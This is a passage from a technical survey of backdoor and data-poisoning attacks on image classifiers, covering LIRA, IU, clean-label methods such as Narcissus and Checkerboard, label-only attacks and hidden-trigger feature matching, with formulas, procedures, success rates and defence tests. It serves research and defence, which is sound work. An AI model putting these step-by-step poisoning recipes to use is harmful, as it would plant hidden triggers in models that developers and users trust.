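The first term is the loss on clean images with their correct labels yᵢ, and minimizing it keeps clean accuracy high. The second term is the loss on the same images with triggers added and the attacker's target labels η(yᵢ), and minimizing it implants the backdoor. The weights α and β balance the two terms. Doan and colleagues use 0.5 for both, so a clean loss of 0.2 and a triggered loss of 1.0 give a combined loss of 0.6.

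The asterisk marks the best generator for the current classifier, the one that minimises

Σᵢ L(f_θ(T_ξ(xᵢ)), η(yᵢ))

while keeping every pixel change within ε. This is the backdoor term again, but now the generator's weights vary and the classifier's stay fixed. The two problems depend on each other, because every change to the classifier alters which generator is best, and the classifier learns from images that the generator produces.

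Doan and colleagues found that updating both networks in rapid alternation could make training slow or unstable. If the backdoor loss quickly reaches zero, for example, the classifier may stop improving on clean images. They therefore keep two copies of the generator. The active copy supplies the classifier's triggers and stays fixed for one full pass through the data, while a working copy keeps learning. For each batch of images, the procedure has three steps:

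1. Make a trial update of the classifier, using clean images and images with triggers from the working copy.
2. Update the working copy so that its triggers succeed more often against this trial classifier.
3. Discard the trial classifier and update the real one, using clean images and images with triggers from the active copy.

At the end of each pass, the working copy replaces the active one. After 50 passes, Doan and colleagues freeze the generator and train only the classifier for the rest of the 1,000 passes. They added this long final stage because the classifier needs several hundred passes to reach full clean accuracy on every dataset except MNIST, where it needs only a few.

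LIRA's attack success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and clean accuracy roughly matched that of models without a backdoor. LIRA has no poisoning rate in the usual sense, since the classifier is trained on every image both with and without a trigger. The attacker must control training and have full access to the model.

Doan and colleagues also tested a harder version, in which the trigger makes the model label each image as the next class in the list instead of a single target class. The success rate was still 94% on CIFAR-10 but only 59% on Tiny ImageNet, close to the model's clean accuracy of 58%. The model probably has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one, so its ordinary mistakes lower the attack's success rate.

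LIRA's triggers are much harder to see than WaNet's warps. When Doan and colleagues repeated the WaNet viewing test with LIRA's images, people got 50.4% of the answers wrong, about the same as guessing. For WaNet, the error rate was 28.0% over genuine and warped images together. The figures for WaNet and the older attacks match those in the WaNet paper, so different people probably viewed LIRA's images.

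The attack may work even with changes too small to store in an ordinary image file. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, report nearly the same success with an ε of 0.002, which is about half a level on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the image would erase much of the trigger. Less would be lost at 0.005, because a change of 1.3 levels rounds to 1.

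LIRA's loss does not require triggers to differ between images, or a trigger made for one image to fail on others. Doan and colleagues rely on the image input to make the generator's triggers vary, but the input-aware experiments showed that a generator can produce the same trigger regardless of its input when nothing in the loss rewards variety.

### One faint trigger for every target class

The main experiments with these three attacks use a single target class. In *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022), the generator also takes a class as input, so the attacker can choose any target at test time, but training the generator still involves the classifier. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim to allow the same choice of targets using only poisoned data. IU produces one trigger for each class and adds it to every image that the attacker wants assigned to that class.

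Poisoning each class separately would take too many images. At about 120 per class, an attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would alter roughly 10% of the training data. IU needs fewer because it gives similar classes related triggers, so images poisoned for one class also help the network learn the triggers for the others.

The attacker finds similar classes by running some of the images through a public classifier trained on ImageNet and reducing each class to a 50-bit code. Each bit records whether the class average is above or below the overall average on one feature. Two classes are linked if their codes differ in fewer than five bits, and the link is stronger the fewer bits differ. A graph convolutional network, which combines information from linked items, then turns this graph of classes into 1,000 triggers.

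Two losses train this network. The attack loss is

L_attack = CE(f_pretrain(x + T_y′), y′)

CE is cross-entropy (the standard classification loss), T_y′ is the trigger for target class y′, and f_pretrain is the public classifier used as the surrogate model. The loss is low when the trigger makes the unpoisoned surrogate output the target class. IU's triggers are therefore partly adversarial examples, and some of their success may not depend on the poisoned images.

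The other loss sets a threshold for image quality. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels that rises as the average squared difference between two images falls:

L_stealth = max(0, p − PSNR)

With the threshold p at 30, a triggered image that scores 28 adds 2 to L_stealth, while one that scores 31 adds nothing, so making the trigger fainter than required does not lower this loss further. The total loss weights L_stealth by 0.99 and L_attack by 0.01, which makes the threshold close to a hard limit.

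The attacker adds the finished triggers to a few training images and changes their labels to the matching target classes. The attack requires no control over training. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over all target classes. Univ is an earlier attack that targets every class using a visible blended pattern. ResNet-50 is a larger version of ResNet-18, and a vision transformer is a different kind of network.

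| Poisoning rate | Univ, ResNet-18 | IU, ResNet-18 | IU, ResNet-50 | IU, vision transformer | IU, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.4 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 5.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.39% | 74.9 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.62% | 92.9 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 75.4 | 72.0 |

On ImageNet, a poisoning rate of 0.16% means two images per class, and 0.62% means eight. The abstract of *IU* reports a 91.3% success rate at 0.16% poisoning, but the detailed results show 72.0% at that rate and reach 91.3% only at 0.62%. IU's advantage over Univ is large with two poisoned images per class but almost gone with eight. Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%, the same as without poisoning.

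Removing all links between classes reduced the success rate from 91.3% to 15.1%, with a threshold of 30 and eight poisoned images per class. The attack's reliance on these links probably explains its weak results on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes offer few neighbours. It succeeded only 23.3% of the time there, although a poisoning rate of 0.16% also meant eight images per class. On ImageNet, the success rate varied by class, from at least 90% for 814 classes to below 50% for 45. The low success rates for the vision transformer suggest that the triggers depend partly on how similar the victim is to the surrogate, a ResNet-18.

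IU's triggers are fainter than Univ's but much stronger than LIRA's. At a score of 30 decibels, pixel values typically change by about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising the threshold to 34 decibels reduces the typical change to about 5 and the success rate to 82.0%. Lin and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible based on example images and similarity formulas, but they did not test this on human viewers.

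IU also returns to a fixed pattern, though with one per class. Averaging the poisoned images would not easily reveal it, because eight per class are too few. In the example of the pixel with a standard deviation of 60, the average would still vary randomly by about 21, well above a trigger of 8. Reconstruction needs only the model and some clean images, and it searches for a trigger that works on every image. Lin and colleagues tested five detection methods, most of which failed, but they did not test Neural Cleanse.

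## Poisoned images that keep their correct labels

Most of the attacks described so far put the target label on images from other classes, and even a crude filter can find some of these. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank by loss the images in a CIFAR-10 training set that contained 100 BadNets images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many with obviously wrong labels. An attacker can avoid these wrong labels by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, as Refool does with its reflections.

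Attacks with an ordinary trigger nearly always fail if the poisoned images keep their correct labels. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 training images with and without changing their labels. The BadNets patch had a success rate of 88.1% with changed labels but only 2.6% with correct ones. For a blended pattern, the rate fell from 78.0% to 1.4%. Even when Turner and colleagues pasted the patch onto 1,250 correctly labelled images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

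A patch on a correctly labeled image fails as a trigger because the network can predict the label without it. In a picture of a truck labeled "bird", only the patch predicts the label, but in a picture of a bird, the bird itself already does. Training also adjusts the weights most for examples that the network gets wrong. With cross-entropy, the standard loss, the gradient on the correct class's score has a magnitude of one minus the probability the network gives that class. That magnitude is 0.02 for a bird picture that the network already classifies with 98% confidence and 0.8 for one at 20%.

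An attacker can make the ordinary content harder for the network to use, poison many more images, or choose a trigger that networks learn more easily. Unlike hidden-trigger attacks, these approaches all put the trigger into the training images, often more faintly than at test time, so a defender can look for it there.

### Making the ordinary content harder to use

Turner and colleagues alter each target-class image so that a network finds it hard to classify but a person does not, and then add the trigger. One of their two methods uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator G to turn short codes into realistic images. They search for a code z₁ that reproduces the target-class image as closely as possible and a code z₂ that does the same for an image of another class. They then mix the codes:

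x = G((1 − τ) · z₁ + τ · z₂)

At τ = 0, the result is an approximate copy of the target-class image, and at τ = 1 it is a copy of the other one. Turner and colleagues used τ = 0.2, at which every image they inspected still matched its label. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, but its example images fit this version.)

The other method makes the training image an adversarial example. Given a separately trained classifier with weights θ, it looks for

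x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

This is the altered image x′ with the highest loss for the correct label y, within a distance ε of the original. Turner and colleagues search for it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. They measure distance as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, not as the largest single change. They set ε = 300, which allows a change of only about 5.4 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

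With a fully visible patch and 75 adversarially altered images (1.5% of the target class), the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. The adversarial method worked better than the GAN. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN's images are blurry and have few strong features, so the network can classify them by learning only a weak link between trigger and label. That link then fails on a sharp test image, such as one of a truck. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them. Consistent with this explanation, a little random noise helped the attack, but a lot hurt it.

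A bright patch in the corner would still attract attention, so Turner and colleagues also tried a fainter one that changes pixel values by only 16. They repeated it in all four corners because developers commonly crop and flip training images at random, which made a patch in a single corner almost useless. This version needed about 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. Wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing it at full strength at test time succeeded nearly always.

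The training losses support the explanation that the network relies on the trigger. Poisoned images had a low loss throughout training with the trigger, but a high loss without it, so the network had not learned to recognise their ordinary content. Overall accuracy did not noticeably change until Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire target class. The network then relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified clean images of that class.

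Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that existing clean-label attacks work less well when the poisoned images come from an image generator. They also measured an unpoisoned model's confidence in the correct label after adding the trigger. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, this confidence averaged 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones, so the generated images were still easier to classify from their content. On a set of pet photographs, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference too small to explain much.

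### Repeating a faint signal in many images

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, do nothing to the ordinary content. They add the same faint signal to a large share of the target class and need no knowledge of the victim's model. For traffic signs, the signal is a wave across the columns of the image:

v(i, j) = Δ · sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the row, j the column and m the number of columns. With strength Δ = 20 and frequency f = 6, a 32-pixel-wide image gets six soft vertical stripes that raise or lower pixel values by up to 20. Barni and colleagues call this almost, but not perfectly, invisible. For handwritten digits they used a simpler signal, a gradual increase in brightness from left to right. A network can easily detect this signal against the digits' uniform dark background but has difficulty detecting it in textured photographs.

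The attack needs many poisoned images. On the digits, Barni and colleagues added a ramp of strength 30 to between 20% and 40% of the images in the target class. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for two of the four target digits.

| Share of target class poisoned | Target 4, test strength 30 | Target 4, test strength 80 | Target 9, test strength 30 | Target 9, test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
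| 20% | 23 | 44 | 67 | 89 |
| 30% | 67 | 90 | 73 | 92 |
| 40% | 69 | 92 | 91 | 99 |

Success fell rapidly when the poisoned share was below 20%. Barni and colleagues estimate that keeping the correct labels requires roughly ten times as many poisoned images. They also point out that if the share is too high, the network may treat the signal as necessary evidence for the target class, rather than just sufficient evidence. It then stops recognising clean members of the class, as happened when Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class.

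The traffic-sign attack poisoned 20% of the target class, about 200 images in a set of 16,000. Across four target signs, success rates ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest trigger used at test time and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven source classes on which it worked best. Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% in every class.

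### A trigger that already points to the target class

Turner and colleagues' adversarial changes make a model less confident that a bird is a bird. Narcissus searches for a trigger that makes it more confident. Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier clean-label attacks need so many images because their triggers are arbitrary patterns with no relation to the target class. Their trigger δ is the pattern that solves

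δ\* = argmin Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the attacker's examples x of the target class t, f_sur is a surrogate model, and ε is the perturbation budget. The search is like that for an adversarial example, but it looks for a single pattern for all images and starts from images that already belong to the target class. The resulting pattern acts as an exaggerated feature of that class. According to Zeng and colleagues, it depends mainly on the features the class's images share and less on the class's boundaries with other classes, so it transfers well to a victim model trained on other data.

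The attacker therefore needs examples of only one class. This suits someone who contributes their own photographs to a face recognition dataset and doesn't know who else is in it. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the surrogate on Tiny ImageNet pictures, none of which belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, and fine-tuned it for five passes on pictures of the target class, birds.
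2. They optimised the trigger with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent and ε = 16.
3. They added it to 25 bird pictures and kept the label "bird".
4. At test time, they multiplied the trigger by three.

With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (0.5% of their class and 0.05% of the training set), the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time. Clean accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% without poisoning. Skipping the fine-tuning step reduced the success rate to 85.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, 50 poisoned images (0.05% of the dataset) gave a success rate of 85.8%. On photographs of 83 celebrities, three poisoned images gave 99.9%, perhaps because faces vary less than general photographs and the images were larger, which left more room for the trigger. In the same comparison, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, but they had claimed success only with far more than 25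 poisoned images.

### A trigger derived without a model or data

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, also look for a trigger that networks learn easily, but they derive it with pencil and paper. They reason that the trigger should change images in a way in which natural images hardly ever differ from one another. Their measure is the Fisher discriminant ratio, which divides the squared distance between the averages of two groups by the variation within the groups. If the attacker adds a pattern δ with strength α to every image, the average shifts by αδ and the variation stays the same. Measured along the most revealing combination of pixels, the ratio is

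S(δ) = (α² / 2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together in natural images. Its inverse gives the most weight to the patterns along which images vary least. For a single quantity with a standard deviation of 60, a shift of 10 gives a ratio of 10² / (2 × 60²), or about 0.01. If the standard deviation is 5, the same shift gives a ratio of 2.

Estimating Σ would require a large set of images, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. They also require the pattern to change red, green and blue equally. The attacker then has to choose a value g between −1 and 1 for each pixel so as to maximise

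λ · Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β · Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, the second covers all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Each squared difference is at most 4, reached when one neighbour is +1 and the other is −1, and each gᵢ² is at most 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, so for any λ and β the best pattern is g(u, v) = (−1)^(u+v) for the pixel in row u and column v, or the same pattern with the signs reversed. In a two-by-two block of pixels, for example, the four neighbouring pairs add 16 to the first sum for a checkerboard but 8 for stripes.

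To poison an image, the attacker adds α to every other pixel and subtracts it from the rest. This takes under 0.1 seconds for the whole training set, while the optimised attacks generally needed between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds. The attacker must still be able to alter some target-class images in the training set.

The derivation proves that the checkerboard maximises a formula, but it doesn't prove that a network will learn the pattern. Yang and colleagues tested eight patterns at equal strength, each on 20 CIFAR-10 images. A pattern computed from the actual covariance of the training images, with the three colours free to differ, succeeded only 10.2% of the time, although it scores highly on the original formula. Requiring equal changes in all colours raised this to 93.5%, and the plain checkerboard reached 95.7%. Vertical stripes reached 84.0%, horizontal stripes 58.4%, and a checkerboard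 of two-by-two-pixel squares only 33.9%. The formula is therefore a useful guide to the spatial pattern, but much of the success depends on the equal-colour rule, which does not follow from the formula.

Yang and colleagues then compared the attack with others on equal budgets, limiting pixel changes to 10 (16 on IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes) and using the same strength in training and at test time. CelebA-8 contains celebrity faces in eight classes, defined by the presence or absence of make-up, an open mouth and a smile. COMBAT trains a trigger generator jointly with other components, and GenBound designs its poisoned images from a mathematical bound on the victim's errors. The last column is from a separate test where each rival used its own published settings and Checkerboard used a strength of 16. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

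| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images | CIFAR-100, 50 images | CelebA-8, 20 images | IN-100, 520 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial changes plus patch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 23.1 |
| Sinusoidal signal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 92.5 |
| Narcissus | 0.5 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 50.1 |
| GenBound | 10.2 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 1.4 | 93.1 |
| COMBAT | 6.1 | 4.8 | 36.5 | 57.7 | 92.2 |
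| Checkerboard | 95.7 | 96.4 | 100 | 83.8 | 100 |

Checkerboard's lead is very large in the first four columns but mostly small in the last, where the sinusoidal signal, which also needs no model or optimisation, reaches 92.5%. The equal budgets put some rivals at a disadvantage, since Narcissus normally triples its trigger's strength at test time and Turner and colleagues' attack normally shows a fully visible patch. The low figures for these two attacks with 500 images are harder to explain, because Zeng and colleagues reported 97.4% for Narcissus with only 25 images, and Turner and colleagues considered 300 enough for their attack. Different target classes may explain part of the gap, as Zeng and colleagues targeted birds and Yang and colleagues targeted aeroplanes by default. This unresolved discrepancy makes the size of Checkerboard's lead uncertain.

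The evidence that Checkerboard itself works is stronger. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was above 90% for every target class, averaged over five runs, and a single poisoned image gave 74.4%. Unpoisoned models assigned at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the networks must have learned the response from the poisoned images. Clean accuracy hardly changed. However, the poisoning rates are much higher as a share of the target class. The 520 poisoned images in IN-100 are 0.4% of the whole set but 40% of the target class, and with 460 images the success rate was only 59.2%.

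Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were less susceptible. On two such networks, the attack succeeded 35.8% and 50.2% of the time with 20 poisoned images, and 53.6% and 76.1% of the time with 100.

A checkerboard is the finest pattern an image can hold, so blurring or compression easily removes it. A moderate blur reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 0.7%, and so did JPEG compression at quality 85, with a loss of one to two points of clean accuracy. An attacker who expects this can use two-by-two-pixel squares and poison 100 images. With these changes, the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time after the blur and 47.5% after compression, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised both figures above 98%.

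### Changing only the labels

A dishonest annotator, by contrast, can change labels but not images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call attacks of this kind "clean-image" backdoors in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. The name is easy to confuse with "clean-label", but these are dirty-label attacks.

The annotator cannot add a trigger, so a feature already in the images must serve as one. The annotator gives the target label to images with that feature, and the network learns to associate the feature with the label. But the feature also occurs in ordinary test images, which the network may then misclassify. Relabelling more images strengthens the backdoor but tends to reduce clean accuracy further. Xu and colleagues report that with an earlier method, FLIP, clean accuracy often fell by more than eight percentage points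 before the attack's success rate passed 50%.

Their own method, GCB, uses a modified GAN to search for a feature that is easy to learn from very few examples. The generator receives an image x, its true class y and a random switch c, which is 0 or 1, and produces a new image x̂ = G(x, c, y). A discriminator D tries to tell real images from generated ones, and a recogniser Q tries to work out from x̂ whether the switch was 0 or 1. The three networks train on

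min over G, Q, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ · E[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

The first two terms push the generator towards variations that occur in real images. The last term is small when Q can identify the value of the switch, so the generator learns to make its outputs for c = 0 and c = 1 clearly different. Because all three networks also receive the class, and the switch is independent of it, that difference tends to be something that varies within a class, such as the background colour. The design doesn't guarantee this, so Xu and colleagues check it by measuring clean accuracy.

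The attacker next uses Q to score each real training image outside the target class by how strongly it resembles the c = 1 version, then gives the highest-scoring images the target label. At test time, the attacker feeds a picture and its true class to the generator with c = 1, and the generator strengthens the feature. The relabelled training images therefore contain the trigger as part of the original photographs.

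The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time with 0.5% of the non-target images relabelled, or about 225 images on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues report success rates above 90%, with clean accuracy falling by less than half a point on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by at most one point on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data still succeeded 90.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.15 points. All these tests gave the generator the true class of the test image, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much less effective the attack would be if the attacker had to guess it. The objective sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the edited test image may differ visibly from the original, though it should still look like a real photograph of its class.

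The trade-off between attack success and accuracy remained on at least one task. On Pascal VOC 2007, where one photograph can carry several labels, an older label-only attack called CIB succeeded 87.5% of the time and GCB 67.5%. But the model's average precision (a score for how well it ranks images by label) on the source class was 74.8% under CIB, compared with 93.5% under GCB.

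## Hiding the trigger from the training data by matching features

Many developers build a classifier by downloading a network already trained on a large dataset, freezing most of its layers and retraining only the last one for their own classes. The frozen layers convert each image into a list of numbers, its position in feature space, and the last layer uses only these numbers. If two images look different to a person but have nearly the same numbers, the last layer will treat them alike. An attacker who knows the frozen layers can use this to implant a backdoor without putting the trigger in any training image.

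### Matching a single test image

The method comes from an attack without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a network misclassify one chosen test image t, such as a particular picture of a fish. They started from a base image b of the class they wanted the network to output, such as a dog, and searched for the poisoned image

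p = argmin ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the position of image x in feature space. The first term is small when the poisoned image has the features of the fish, and the second is small when the image looks like the dog. The constant β balances the two.

The search alternates between two steps. The first moves the pixels a little in the direction that brings the features closer to those of the fish. The second pulls every pixel part of the way back towards the dog picture:

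x_new = (x̂ + λβ · b) / (1 + λβ)

Here, x̂ is the image after the first step and λ is the step size. If λβ is 0.25 and the first step has moved a pixel from 100 to 110, the second step moves it back to (110 + 25) / 1.25 = 108.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet. They retrained its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poisoned image with its correct label. In 1,099 trials, each targeting a different test image, the network misclassified the target every time. Its median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The decision boundary, which separates the two classes in feature space, rotated by an average of 23 degrees, which put the poisoned image on the side of its label. The target lay close to the poisoned image, so it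 ended up on the same side. The success rate was perfect partly because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights for only 1,801 training images and could therefore fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

A single poisoned image no longer worked when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. They had given a frog picture the features of an aeroplane, but retraining changed the early layers so that the frog's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. To prevent this, they made 50 poisoned images from different base images and blended the test image into each at 30% opacity. The network then classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. This method is of little use for hiding a trigger, because blending in a picture that carries the trigger would put the trigger back into the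 training data.

### From one test image to a reusable trigger

Saha and colleagues turned this method into the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack by replacing the single test image with source-class images that carry a patch. The attacker takes a source-class image s, pastes the patch onto it with the BadNets formula to get s̃, and picks a target-class image t. The poisoned image z is the solution of

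argmin ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The poisoned image has the same label as the target-class image, and the perturbation budget ε keeps the two looking alike. Within that budget, the attacker makes the poisoned image's features as close as possible to those of the patched source image. The attacker adds only the poisoned image to the training set.

A poison made from one such pair might only make the model misclassify the same source image with the patch in the same place. To make the trigger work on new images and in any position, Saha and colleagues optimise K poisons together:

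1. Pick K random target-class images and use them as the starting versions of the poisons.
2. Pick K random source-class images and paste the patch at a random position on each.
3. Pair each poison with a different patched image that is close to it in feature space.
4. Move each poison towards the features of its partner with one step of projected gradient descent.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new source images and new patch positions until the total feature distance is small.

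Because the partners keep changing, each poison moves towards the region that patched source images occupy rather than towards any one of them. The one-to-one pairing prevents all the poisons from approaching the same few patched images. The program goes through the poisons in turn, pairs each with the nearest patched image still available, and removes that image from the list. Suppose poison A is at distance 1 from patched image P and 4 from Q, while poison B is at distance 2 from P and 3 from Q. If the program pairs A with P first, it must pair B with Q even though B is closer to P, so the two poisons move towards different images.

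### How the poisons move the decision boundary

Suppose feature space has only two dimensions, u and v. The first, u, is negative for source-class objects and positive for target-class objects, and the second, v, measures how strongly the feature extractor responds to the patch. Because v doesn't help classify clean images, a model trained only on them may assign an image to the target class whenever u is positive. The table uses invented positions to show what changes when the training set includes a poisoned image with the target label.

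| Image | Position (u, v) | Score before poisoning, u | Score after poisoning, u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source image | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Clean target image | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poison, labelled as target | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| New source image with patch | (−1.2, 1.8) | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| New source image, weak response to patch | (−1.8, 1) | −1.8 | −0.8 |

The clean model gives the poison a negative score, which puts it in the source class and contradicts its label. Training reduces this error by tilting the boundary, for instance from the line u = 0 to the line u + v = 0. The model still classifies both clean images correctly. The first new patched source image now gets a positive score, although the model never trained on a patched image. The second stays in the source class because the patch changed its features too little.

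Saha and colleagues plotted the features from one of their experiments and found a similar shift. Before poisoning, most patched source images lay on the source side of the boundary, and afterwards some of them lay on the target side.

The example also suggests that the attack should work about as well as BadNets when the layers that produce the features stay frozen. BadNets would add patched source images falsely labeled as the target class. A well-made hidden-trigger poison has the same label and nearly the same features as one of those images, so the last layer trains on almost the same example in either attack.

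### Results when the attacker knows the frozen layers

Saha and colleagues ran their main experiments on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and retrained only its last layer. They drew ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and trained a separate two-class classifier for each pair. For each class, they used separate sets of 200 images for making poisons, 800 for training and 100 for testing. The triggers were random patterns of coloured squares, 30 by 30 pixels on images of 224 by 224, just under 2% of the image area. They generated 400 poisons with a perturbation budget of 16, selected the 100 with the closest feature match, and added them to the 800 training images of the target class. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics card.

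They then pasted the patch at ten random positions on each source-class test image. A clean model classified 98.7% of these patched images correctly, but the poisoned model only 43.7%. On images without the patch, the poisoned model's accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% for a clean model. With two classes, every mistake on a source image assigns it to the target class, so the attack success rate was 56.3%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs. The poisoning rate was high, as the 100 poisons made up about 11% of the enlarged target class and 6% of the training set.

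The comparison with BadNets supports the reasoning above. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, so lower accuracy on patched images means a stronger attack.

| Poisons added | Clean accuracy, hidden trigger | Patched source images, hidden trigger | Patched source images, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 55.5 |
| 100 | 98.2 | 43.7 | 42.4 |
| 200 | 97.6 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 400 | 96.1 | 21.4 | 22.3 |

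Hiding the trigger weakened the attack by at most five points, a small difference compared with the variation between pairs. Accuracy on patched images also changed little with the perturbation budget, from 46.0% at a budget of 8 to 42.2% at 32. It changed far more with patch size, from 63.0% for a 15 by 15 patch to 11.8% for a 60 by 60 patch. A patch that large can cover part of the object, so some of these mistakes may be unrelated to the backdoor.

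The similarity of the two classes made little difference. On ten pairs of dog breeds, accuracy on patched images fell from 94.7% to 41.9%. On ten random CIFAR-10 pairs, it fell from 99.3% to 18.2%, but Saha and colleagues used 800 poisoned images for those pairs and an 8 by 8 pixel patch, which covers about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image.

The attack is harder on a classifier with more classes, because it succeeds only if the model outputs the target class rather than another wrong one. With 20 ImageNet classes and 400 poisons, the model classified 69.3% of patched images from the chosen source class as the target class. When Saha and colleagues tried to make the patch work on images from every other class, the success rate was 30.7%, against 5% for random guessing. They suggest that a small set of poisons cannot represent the features of so many kinds of patched image. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes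 and a single source class, the success rate was 36.0% with 400 poisons and 63.4% with 1,000 poisons.

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) later extended the attack to newer networks in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. They added 600 poisons to the full ImageNet training set, a poisoning rate of about 0.05%, and again retrained only the last layer. Over ten random pairs, the average success rate ranged from 34.8% on ResNet-50 to 83.9% on CaiT, a vision transformer. On ViT-Base, another vision transformer, it was 61.4%, compared with 69.6% for BadNets. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed on any network. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the same method to speech classifiers, altering recordings from the target class until their features match those of source recordings that contain the trigger.

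### A test with spectral signatures

Saha and colleagues also checked whether a defence called spectral signatures could find the poisons. It removes the training images whose features deviate most along the direction in which their class varies most. They specified which class contained the poisons and set the defence to remove 135 of the 900 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. It removed no poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and removed 8 and 55 in the other two.

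Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisons on average, so the defence did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The poisons must therefore have been less extreme than many clean images on the defence's measure. Saha and colleagues say the defence failed because the poisons were not separated from the clean target images. If so, the poisons probably moved only part of the way towards the patched source images, which was still enough to shift the boundary. This result concerns only one defence, and Abbasi and colleagues report that some other methods detect the older single-image attacks based on feature matching at very high rates.

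### What the attacker has to know

The attack depends on the victim using the same feature extractor as the attacker, or one that produces similar features. A poisoned image contains no patch, so it resembles a patched source image only in the feature space the attacker made it for. A different network may place it among ordinary target-class images, in which case the model learns nothing about the patch from its label.

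For single-image attacks, an attacker can partly get around this by matching features on several networks at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) does this and rescales the distances so that no one network dominates the search. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that using several networks raised the Poison Frogs attack's success rate against unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69% with 250 poisons. They did not report the same test for the hidden-trigger attack.

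Knowing the network also helps the attacker less if the victim retrains more of it. Saha and colleagues made poisons that matched the features of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which is followed by three more layers. Accuracy on patched source images rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer to 64.6% when the victim retrained all three, so the attack's success rate fell from about 50% to 35%. Even this test favoured the attacker, because the convolutional layers that produced the matched features stayed frozen. If the victim retrains those too, the network can learn to separate the poisons from the patched images, as a network did with the frog and the aeroplane in the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues.

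### Why a later benchmark found much lower success rates

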